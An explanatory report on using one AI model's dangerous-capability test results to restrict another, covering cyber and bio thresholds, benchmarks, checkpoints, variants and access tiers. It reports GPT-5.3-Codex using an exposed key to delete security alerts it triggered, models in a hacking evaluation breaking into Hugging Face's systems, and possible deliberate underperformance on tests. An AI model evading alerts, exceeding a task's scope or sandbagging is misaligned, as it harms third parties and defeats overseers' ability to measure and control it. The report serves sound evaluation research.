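# Using One AI Model's Test Results to Restrict Another: Extrapolation and Capability Thresholds

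## Capability thresholds, model variants and access restrictions

An AI company may have test scores for one model and need to decide who can use another that hasn't been fully tested. The tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The second model may be a later version saved from the same training run, a version that refuses fewer requests, or a replacement still in training. The company can wait until that model has been fully tested, or restrict it now based on the first model's scores. A government with power over the company faces the same choice.

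### Thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. Safeguards are whatever limits what users can get out of a model: refusals that the developer trains into it, classifiers that screen requests and answers for misuse, and controls on accounts. Developers write their thresholds into published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve such policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

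OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Both thresholds concern severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes obstacles that now stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It can do this by carrying out whole attacks automatically, from first contact to final effect, against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in a real attack. A hardened target is one that someone has worked to secure.

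The Critical threshold is much more demanding. A model with tools reaches it if it can find flaws in many hardened critical systems that are in real use and turn them into working zero-day exploits, covering "all severity levels" and "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is code that breaks into software through a flaw its maker does not yet know about. A model also counts as Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can work out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry out the whole attack.

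A High model needs strong security while OpenAI develops it, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must also halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

This wording contains no numbers. It leaves unclear how many systems count as "many" and whether a model that finds only moderately serious flaws meets "all severity levels". These questions became practical in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted one expert who thought that, on a plain reading, the models had met the Critical standard, but also reported that the phrase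 about severity levels left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions on the point.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes High in plain language as including working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds similar to Critical. Critical differs in requiring exploits of every severity, against many systems, without human help. The labels also have different meanings across companies. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, while Microsoft grades risk from low to critical, so "critical" in one company's policy cannot be assumed to match a level in another's.

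### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Dangerous-capability benchmarks for hacking come in three common forms.

Capture-the-flag exercises come from human hacking contests. The organiser hides a secret string, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed program or server, and the contestant proves the break-in by producing the string. The score is the share of flags found. OpenAI reported 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025. In exploit-development benchmarks, the tester supplies the flaw and the model has to write code that uses it. A simulated network, often called a cyber range, imitates an organisation's computers. The model starts with access to one machine and has to work its way to a goal such as a protected database, and testers can count how many steps of the attack it completes.

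Each form captures only part of what the thresholds describe. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an exploit-development benchmark. But ExploitBench uses known flaws, and the Critical definition is about unknown ones. The answers might also have been in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and had experts use the model to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and built working attacks from them. OpenAI based its Critical finding on all of this evidence, and the expert work bears most directly on the definition.

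Under the *Preparedness Framework*, automated tests measure "proxies" for a capability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance which suggests that the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, then reviews the results and can call for slower work, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or studies by outside laboratories. It judges from all the evidence whether the model has crossed the threshold.

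A low score is ambiguous too. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers support, recommends checking whether a model failed a task because it was unable to do it, refused, or deliberately underperformed. Scores also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Testers run the model through a harness (the software, tools and instructions around it) and give it an inference budget (the computation, text or number of attempts it may use on a task). Changing any of these can change the same model's score.

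It also matters who ran the test. Vendor-reported results, including every Astra figure above, are those published by the company that built the model. Third-party results come from another organization, though the developer often still controls what access that organization gets.

### Which model took the test

The tested model is the one the testers ran, at a particular point in its training and in a particular configuration, and the score belongs to that model. The untested model is the one to which someone applies the result, though it has had only part of the same test or none of it.

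The difference between the tested version of a model and the released one can be small. OpenAI measured Astra's published exploit scores with the looser access it gives approved security workers, so strictly speaking, the version ordinary customers get is untested on those tasks. Testing a different version is normal and mostly sensible. OpenAI aims to run its dangerous-capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide the ability being measured, and this can require a separate version of the model.

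A variant shares most of its training with another model but differs in checkpoint, fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training for some purpose), safeguards or tools. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as based on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and to do better at certain security tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol with its outer filters switched off is also a variant of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it involves no new training.

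A checkpoint is a saved state of a model at one point in its training. If a company tests the checkpoint from week ten and releases the one from week fourteen, the released model has had four more weeks of training than the one tested.

A successor is a later model that has had substantial new training and that its developer expects to be more capable. GPT-6 Astra is a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Sol High and Astra Critical, so applying Sol's rating to Astra would have rated Astra one level too low. By contrast, OpenAI rated both Sol and its variant GPT-5.6-Cyber High.

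Three claims about capability thresholds are often confused: that a model has crossed one, that the developer "cannot rule out" that it has, and that the developer expects a future model to cross one. OpenAI took all three positions within a year. In December 2025 it planned as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on September 1 it found that Astra met Critical. A developer can also set the level that triggers action below the real threshold, leaving a margin called a safety buffer to allow for test error and later gains.

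### Kinds of restriction

An access restriction is any limit on who may use a model or what they may use it for. It can start well before the model has customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment (the company's own use of the model) and external deployment, with protections at each stage.

Internal restrictions are the least visible to outsiders. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it moved the model into isolated test environments and reduced its access to networks and tools. It also strengthened protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. *Pacing model development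 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used for OpenAI's monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

Developers usually restrict customers' access through vetted-user tiers, which give people who prove who they are and what they do more access than the public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a request for demonstration code for an already public flaw, which a defender could use to check a repair. The default model returned a notice that the system had flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, whereas approved users could get help. OpenAI required stronger identity checks and account controls for the most permissive level. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers in OpenAI's later programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol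 without the system-level guardrails, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work, such as confirming that an exploit functions.

Developers can also widen access in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to selected Daybreak Red customers on November 5, 2026, and planned to extend it to all approved customers in that tier over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The delay lets the company observe a small group of users before it expands access.

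The bluntest option is to delay a model or not release it at all. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. A model with the highest rating can still be released eventually. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company then released the model broadly on September 3 with its Critical rating in place.

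### Why developers act before the tests are in

Developers already routinely use one model's test results to judge that another is safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum calls this method relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe enough to release, the developer may conclude that the new one is acceptable too. This method at least involves running quick tests on the new model. Developers who restrict a model because a related model scored high apply the same reasoning in the other direction, sometimes before they have tested the new model at all.

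The main reason to restrict one model based on another's test results is that thorough testing takes time. Automated benchmarks are fairly quick to run, but expert attacks and studies with human participants, which provide better evidence, are slower. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding on Astra. Testing earlier only partly helps, because a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet been fine-tuned.

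Safeguards can take even longer. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and was still strengthening its protections with each launch up to September. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, which use requests written to get around a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time and Astra 91.5%. A developer that starts this work only after the last test result will have a finished model without adequate safeguards for its release. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for work on safeguards to begin once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding.

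A model can also cause harm before release. Someone can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it can do damage by itself during a test. In the Hugging Face incident, agents running a hacking evaluation compromised another company's systems, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the model responsible as unreleased. A policy that restricted nothing until test results were complete would not have covered the testing itself.

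Much of the burden of acting early falls on defenders. Axios reported in August 2026 that many were already facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

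## The argument from a tested model to an untested one

A developer that restricts one model because of another model's score relies on an argument it rarely writes out. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The tested model's score is accurate.
2. The score tracks the ability that the capability threshold names.
3. The untested model will be at least as able as the tested one.
4. This makes a crossing likely enough to justify the particular restriction.

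If all four hold, the developer should restrict the untested model now. Any of them can fail while the others stand.

A score can be too high because of contamination or a loophole in the test, or too low because of refusals or a poor harness. Only an inflated score weakens the case for a restriction, since the case gets stronger if the tested model is more capable than its score suggests.

An accurate benchmark score may not show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's High and Critical cybersecurity thresholds describe attacks on defended targets, but most benchmarks include no defenders. A model might capture every flag in a hacking contest and still be unable to attack a company whose security staff are watching the network.

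The untested model may also be less able than the tested one. Training that improves one skill can weaken another, and developers often release small, cheap models after large ones. An untested model that is at least as able is sure to cross the threshold only if the tested model did. If the tested model fell short, the untested one has to be better by some margin to cross it, and the developer has to estimate that margin.

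Whether the last premise holds depends on the restriction as much as on the model. A 10% chance that the model crosses the threshold might be a good reason to start building safeguards but a poor reason to cancel a release, which is a much bigger sacrifice.

Doubts about the premises compound. Someone who gives each of the first three an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all three together about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This is the chance that the test result gives a sound reason to think the untested model has crossed the threshold. The chance that the model has crossed it is a separate figure, since it could have done so even if the test was uninformative.

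### OpenAI's December 2025 warning

On December 10, 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. It expected upcoming models to keep improving, and said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. It did not name any upcoming model or give a date. Axios' headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, used "likely" where OpenAI had written "could".

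OpenAI scored the two models by the same rule, according to their system cards, the documents that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The card for GPT-5 and the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) both describe 16 attempts at each challenge and a measure called pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

This rule can make a model's score much higher than its single-try success rate. If a model has a chance p of solving a challenge on one try, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)¹². If every challenge were equally hard, a pass@12 score of 76% would require a single-try success rate of only about 11%, and a score of 27% would require under 3%. If the model instead always solved some challenges and never solved the rest, its single-try rate would equal its pass@12 score.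 The 76% score is therefore compatible with a single-try rate anywhere from about 11% to 76%. The single-try rate matters more to an attacker who has to avoid detection than to one who can easily retry.

Both models had the same number of attempts, but the attempts weren't equally long. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten context windows per attempt. A context window is the amount of text a model can work with at once. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to work across several windows through compaction, which condenses the work so far so that the model can continue. OpenAI named this ability to keep going on long tasks as one of the main causes of the improvement.

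GPT-5 was also a low starting point. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that the older model o3 did best on the professional-level challenges and that GPT-5 showed no apparent improvement over earlier releases. A comparison that began with o3 would have shown a smaller rise.

OpenAI described the GPT-5 results as likely lower bounds, and an outside result supports this. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI systems' hacking abilities, entered GPT-5 in live contests against human teams (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025). GPT-5 came 25th in one of the year's hardest contests, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place below the team ranked third in the world. Both results can be right, because contest rank and share of challenges solved are different measures, but a reader who knew only the 27% would have badly underrated GPT-5.

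The bigger problem with the comparison is that GPT-5 is a general model, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a coding specialist from a later generation. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on the November system card, gives a score of 50% for GPT-5-Codex, the coding model of the GPT-5 generation. So 23 of the 49 percentage points separate a general model from a coding model of the same generation. The other 26 combine the effects of a newer generation and compaction.

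OpenAI's cyber range, a set of simulated networks, shows the same thing more clearly. The November card gives results for four models on four of the older scenarios. GPT-5 solved none, GPT-5-Codex two, GPT-5.1 one, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all four. GPT-5-Codex, the older coding model, beat GPT-5.1, the newer general one, though on only a few scenarios. A forecast about "each new model" has to cover general models too, and the rise from 27% to 76% doesn't show how much they had improved.

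Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, found no rise. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of its 17 medium-difficulty challenges and none of its 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1 respectively. Irregular had too little time to experiment much with compaction, which may explain the result. If so, the gain depended heavily on that one feature of the set-up. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* calls the backward step bizarre. It also quotes the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who hoped that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was asking why the company couldn't wait a few more days for Irregular to try compaction. His complaint seems fair, because a rerun would have shown whether the two sets of results really conflicted.

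#### From flags to the High threshold

Capture-the-flag was only one of three tests OpenAI used to judge whether a model had reached High. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. The cyber range tests whether a model can run a full attack. To test consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, which measures whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. It counted success on a single try, because an attacker who makes frequent mistakes can't run operations at scale and may get caught. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on both CVE-Bench and capture-the-flag.

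OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient. A poor result on any one of them is therefore a reason to place a model below High, but even excellent results on all three can't establish that a model has reached it. A developer that extrapolates from such results to an untested model can conclude at most that it can't rule out High for that model.

*ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that if a model excels at every test a developer has, the developer should either treat it as High or find harder tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had partly conceded this by recommending harder cyber tests in the same review that kept the model below High.

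A comment by OpenAI's Fouad Matin gives another reason to doubt that the 76% measured the right ability. He told Axios that the "forcing function" behind the warning was how long models could now work on their own. This allows brute-force attacks, which try one approach after another until one works. He added that such attacks are easier to defend against and that any defended environment would catch them "pretty easily". They may therefore not help much with one route to High, automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Persistence could matter a great deal for the other route, automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, because a model can do much of that on its own copy of the software, where no defender is watching.

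#### A forecast that needed further progress

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High, and a successor that was only as good would have been too. OpenAI's warning therefore depended on the next models improving by an unknown amount, and two scores from such different models are a weak basis for estimating it. Improvement was not guaranteed either. GPT-5 had just failed to beat o3 on capture-the-flag, and in the same round of cyber range tests the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini did better than the full GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI thought this was likely because the full model typically worked at shorter length.

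The warning holds up against these objections mainly because it had to justify so little. On December 10, OpenAI committed to stronger safeguards, more testing and a future programme of tiered access for defenders, but it did not withhold any model. A modest chance that some model would reach High in the coming months is enough to justify those commitments.

### What happened to the next two coding models

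Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and judged it below High. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes a third large jump on the professional capture-the-flag test and repeats OpenAI's plan to treat every new model as if it could reach High. Paid users got the model the same day. Vetted security professionals could apply for an invitation-only pilot with more permissive models.

GPT-5.2-Codex got OpenAI's best capture-the-flag score yet, but it did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the cyber range. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives pass rates of 72.7% for the newer model and 81.8% for the older one. The difference is one scenario out of 11, so it may mean little. The newer model failed two scenarios that the older one had solved and solved one that the older one had failed, using a route the designers hadn't intended. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High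 because it wasn't consistent enough.

On February 5, 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. But the model had passed all three of OpenAI's canary thresholds, which are scores that serve as an early warning, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High. The table gives the results for the three coding models, with cyber range figures from the enlarged set of 15 scenarios that OpenAI used in February.

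| Model | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Cyber range | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 76% | 80% | 60% | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | Highest so far | 87% | 53% | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 80% | Treated as High |

OpenAI's December warning led with the capture-the-flag score, but by February that score was the same for GPT-5.2-Codex, which was below High, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which was treated as High. Nearly all the improvement was on the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out its flaw and break in. Earlier models had done this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

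The cyber range has its own weaknesses as evidence. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 trials, and the networks have no active defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex also twice made progress through a logging service that exposed secrets by mistake. In one case, it found a key, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and took the flag. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the model then failed that scenario. Whether such a success should count is disputed. It inflates the score for the skill the scenario was meant to test, but real attackers also break in by unplanned routes, and *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* had already argued that models should get credit for doing so.

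The February results contain a small inference from one model to another. OpenAI gives the general model GPT-5.2 Thinking a pass rate of 47% (7 out of 15), although that model never took four new scenarios and has no results listed for them. The rate is 47% only if those four count as failures. Counting them that way is reasonable, since GPT-5.2-Codex had failed all four.

Irregular's results were mixed again. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of runs on its network attack challenges, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but did slightly worse on finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%) and about the same on evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which Irregular ran in a different harness, scored 100% on network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out attacks in many stages. Irregular's results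 alone gave little reason to place these models on different sides of a capability threshold.

#### How well the forecast did

OpenAI's December post said only that each new model could reach High. No single result could have contradicted that, including GPT-5.2-Codex falling short, so a model reaching High 57 days later doesn't show that OpenAI had predicted it.

OpenAI made a firmer prediction in its November and December system cards, where it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. That decision fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI also designed the tests, set the passing scores and made the decision, and a company that expects a crossing soon may be readier to see a possible one. This is sensible for safety, but it makes the decision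 weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

By August 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as assessed at High, without the February reservation. The December forecast was therefore probably right that High was close. The capture-the-flag trend gave it little support, though, as the trend had flattened by the time OpenAI changed its classification.

The forecast also helped OpenAI prepare safeguards early, which was useful whether or not it named the right model. OpenAI said the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex had taken months of work, so the company must have begun before it had that model's final results. They included monitoring conversations, sending some risky requests to a less capable model, and checking the identity of people who often used the riskier functions. A month later OpenAI extended the precaution from its coding models to its main line with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the *GPT-5.4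 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

### The biology warning of June 2025

OpenAI had given a similar warning about biology six months before the one about hacking. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on June 18, stated that the company expected upcoming models to reach High in that field. A model at this level could give meaningful help to novices with basic training who want to create a biological or chemical threat. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level.

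This was a stronger claim than the one in December, since OpenAI wrote that models *will* reach High, not that they could. But it offered less evidence. The post contained no series of scores and placed o3 below High, and OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would actually make a bioweapon. The least certain step here is inferring ability from a test score. A hacking test can end with a real break-in, but nobody can ethically check whether a novice with a chatbot could produce a pathogen. OpenAI planned laboratory studies in which novices attempt harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, but it was already putting safeguards in place.

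A month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks using a browser and other tools, and treated it as High in biology. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says OpenAI did this as a precaution because it lacked definitive evidence, the same reason the company later gave for GPT-5.3-Codex. In December, Axios wrote that the agent "did indeed rate" High, which makes the precaution sound like a successful prediction.

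*ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out that on OpenAI's tests the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3. OpenAI treated GPT-5, like the agent, as High in biology, but SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, found it broadly similar to o3. On SecureBio's virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%, while human experts scored 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

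Here the four-premise argument applies in reverse, from GPT-5 to o3. If OpenAI couldn't rule out High for GPT-5, and o3 was about as able, then it couldn't rule out High for o3 either, though it had placed o3 below the threshold that June. Perhaps o3 was already close to the threshold and OpenAI had become more cautious. The agent's tools may also have made a difference that benchmarks didn't capture, but that explains GPT-5's classification less well. In either case, OpenAI's change of classification doesn't show that its models had become much more dangerous in a month or two. The change probably had less practical effect than the labels suggest, because o3 already had early versions of the safeguards.

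OpenAI defended the last premise, that the chance that the threshold had been crossed justified the restriction. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the company couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he called releasing it without comprehensive safeguards "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, agreed, and its *Risky Business* presents the classification, made without definitive evidence, as a practice for other developers to follow. Both positions are consistent with the weak evidence about the agent's ability, because they rest on how bad the outcome would be.

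### Astra: early evidence about the same model

OpenAI's statements about Astra in August and September 2026 involve a different inference from its warnings of June and December 2025, though they can look similar. The earlier warnings predicted what later models would do, but in August 2026 OpenAI had Astra and was testing it.

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations of Astra. It called the evaluations preliminary and said that testing would continue. Because OpenAI tested Astra itself, it did not have to assume that Astra was at least as capable as some other model. Some development continued over the following weeks, so the September version may have differed from the early August one, but far less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max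 differed from GPT-5. It remained uncertain whether the early results were accurate and whether they showed the abilities in the Critical definition.

OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" fits a 15% chance that the threshold was crossed as well as an 85% chance, and the company published no probability. To use the phrase, it needed only results strong enough that it could no longer defend rating Astra only High. Better evidence could have settled the question either way. For example, if experts had worked with Astra for weeks against hardened software and got nowhere, that could have shown that the model was below the threshold.

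On September 1 OpenAI said it now believed that Astra meets the Critical threshold. During the test on recent browser flaws, Astra had found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led work, its browser attack ran commands on the computer itself, and its operating-system attack went from an ordinary user account to full control.

These are demonstrations of the ability itself, which the February decision on GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. But the definition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and the expert attacks OpenAI described cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. If not, it made a reasonable inference from a few hard targets to many.

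A "cannot rule out" finding can precede either a launch or a delay, depending on whether the safeguards are ready. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without knowing whether the model was High, because it already had the safeguards for High in place. It slowed Astra's release while it determined that model's capability level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

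OpenAI blurred the distinction between these cases in its August post when it recalled the biology warning of June 2025 and wrote that it was "applying the same principle" to Astra. Both cases do involve preparing before the evidence is complete. But the biology warning could turn out wrong because the next models failed to improve, whereas the statement about Astra could mislead only if the tests of Astra were misleading.

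One restriction from that summer did apply to models that nobody could have tested. OpenAI held back some of the larger reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, that were meant to train future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest on August 28, after setting new security requirements for the training environment. OpenAI hardened its training systems after the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, so it was limiting the training of future models partly because of what other models had done.

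## How variants of one model differ in tests

A test result from one variant of a model is usually better evidence about another variant than a result from a different model. But two variants can still score very differently.

Whether one variant's test result applies to another depends on which is stronger at the dangerous task. A developer can justify restricting a model with a high score from a weaker variant, since the stronger model should also score high. A low score from a weaker variant shows very little, so clearing a model for release requires a low score from a variant at least as strong. A high score from a stronger variant may not carry over to a weaker one. Variants have to be compared on the dangerous task itself because they don't always rank the same way from one task to the next.

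### Checkpoints

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a system card reporting its dangerous-capability tests. On many tests o1 scored worse than o1-preview, the earlier trial version. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes an explanation that the card had left out. According to an OpenAI employee known online as Roon, OpenAI had run the dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that didn't follow instructions as well, and the released model was better.

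Poor instruction-following can lower a model's score a lot. A model that ignores the required answer format or misuses a tool will fail tasks it knows how to do. The early checkpoint may therefore have been nearly as capable as the released one and still have scored well below it.

Asked why OpenAI hadn't tested the current version, Roon replied that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards. He added that the tests were meant more to certify that models aren't dangerous than to measure their abilities strictly. But testing a weaker checkpoint can't certify that the current version isn't dangerous. As thezvi pointed out, a safety decision needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and these tests gave a lower bound.

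The mistake probably didn't change o1's classification by much. OpenAI had rated the model low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. thezvi thought the released model might deserve medium in more areas and would have been surprised by a high rating, but this was the kind of guess the tests were meant to replace.

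Test results under the name Claude Mythos Preview also came from two versions of the model, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. One was an early internal checkpoint, and the other was a much stronger version from April, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch combined hacking benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. Some people had nevertheless argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch suggests that the existence of two versions may help explain the disagreement.

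#### An early version that was stronger

Later checkpoints aren't always more capable. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR tested a model called Model 3 Early. According to a review of the system card on thezvi, this was an early version of the same model, and it "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". (AI R&D is the research and engineering used to build better AI.) Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports only that METR tested the underlying model before release, and doesn't mention that the tested version differed from the released one.

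The same article gives a possible reason for the difference. During training, Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. By Anthropic's estimate, the released model performs about as well in those areas as Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. If Model 3 Early was made before those limits took full effect, it would have been better at this kind of work. thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model deliberately to stay under a threshold for how much its models accelerate its own research. Anthropic has been open about limiting these skills, but there is no direct evidence that the threshold was the motive.

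METR's two conclusions about the early version of the model apply differently to the weaker released version. METR thought the early version was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but wasn't certain. If the early version couldn't, the released version almost certainly can't either. METR also found the early version a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier release, on tasks with checkable answers, but this may overstate the released version's improvement in AI research. The passages that thezvi quotes from the card have "Claude Mythos 5.2" in square brackets in place of METR's name for the model, so a quick reader would take both conclusions as results for the released version.

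Testing the stronger version was still sensible in this case, because a test of only the released version would have been a poor guide to the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI has its largest effect inside the company, where staff can use models that customers never get. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the systems behind the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic were unreleased internal models.

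The version behind a model name can also change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. Two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore come from different versions. A developer can check how much this matters by running the same quick tests on both versions. If they score about the same across many tasks, results from slower, more expensive tests of one are probably good enough for the other.

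### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change both a model's capabilities and which requests it refuses. OpenAI's specialised cyber models were changed in both ways, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

ExploitGym, an exploit-development benchmark, has the most published scores for these models. The original version has 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system).

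OpenAI's scores come from two announcements. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives the mid-2026 scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives the November scores for the two newer cyber models, and The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* adds the score for Astra.

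| Model | Type | ExploitGym, mid-2026 | ExploitGym, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 25.95% | |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Specialised | 39.5% | |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Specialised | | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Specialised | | 48.5% |

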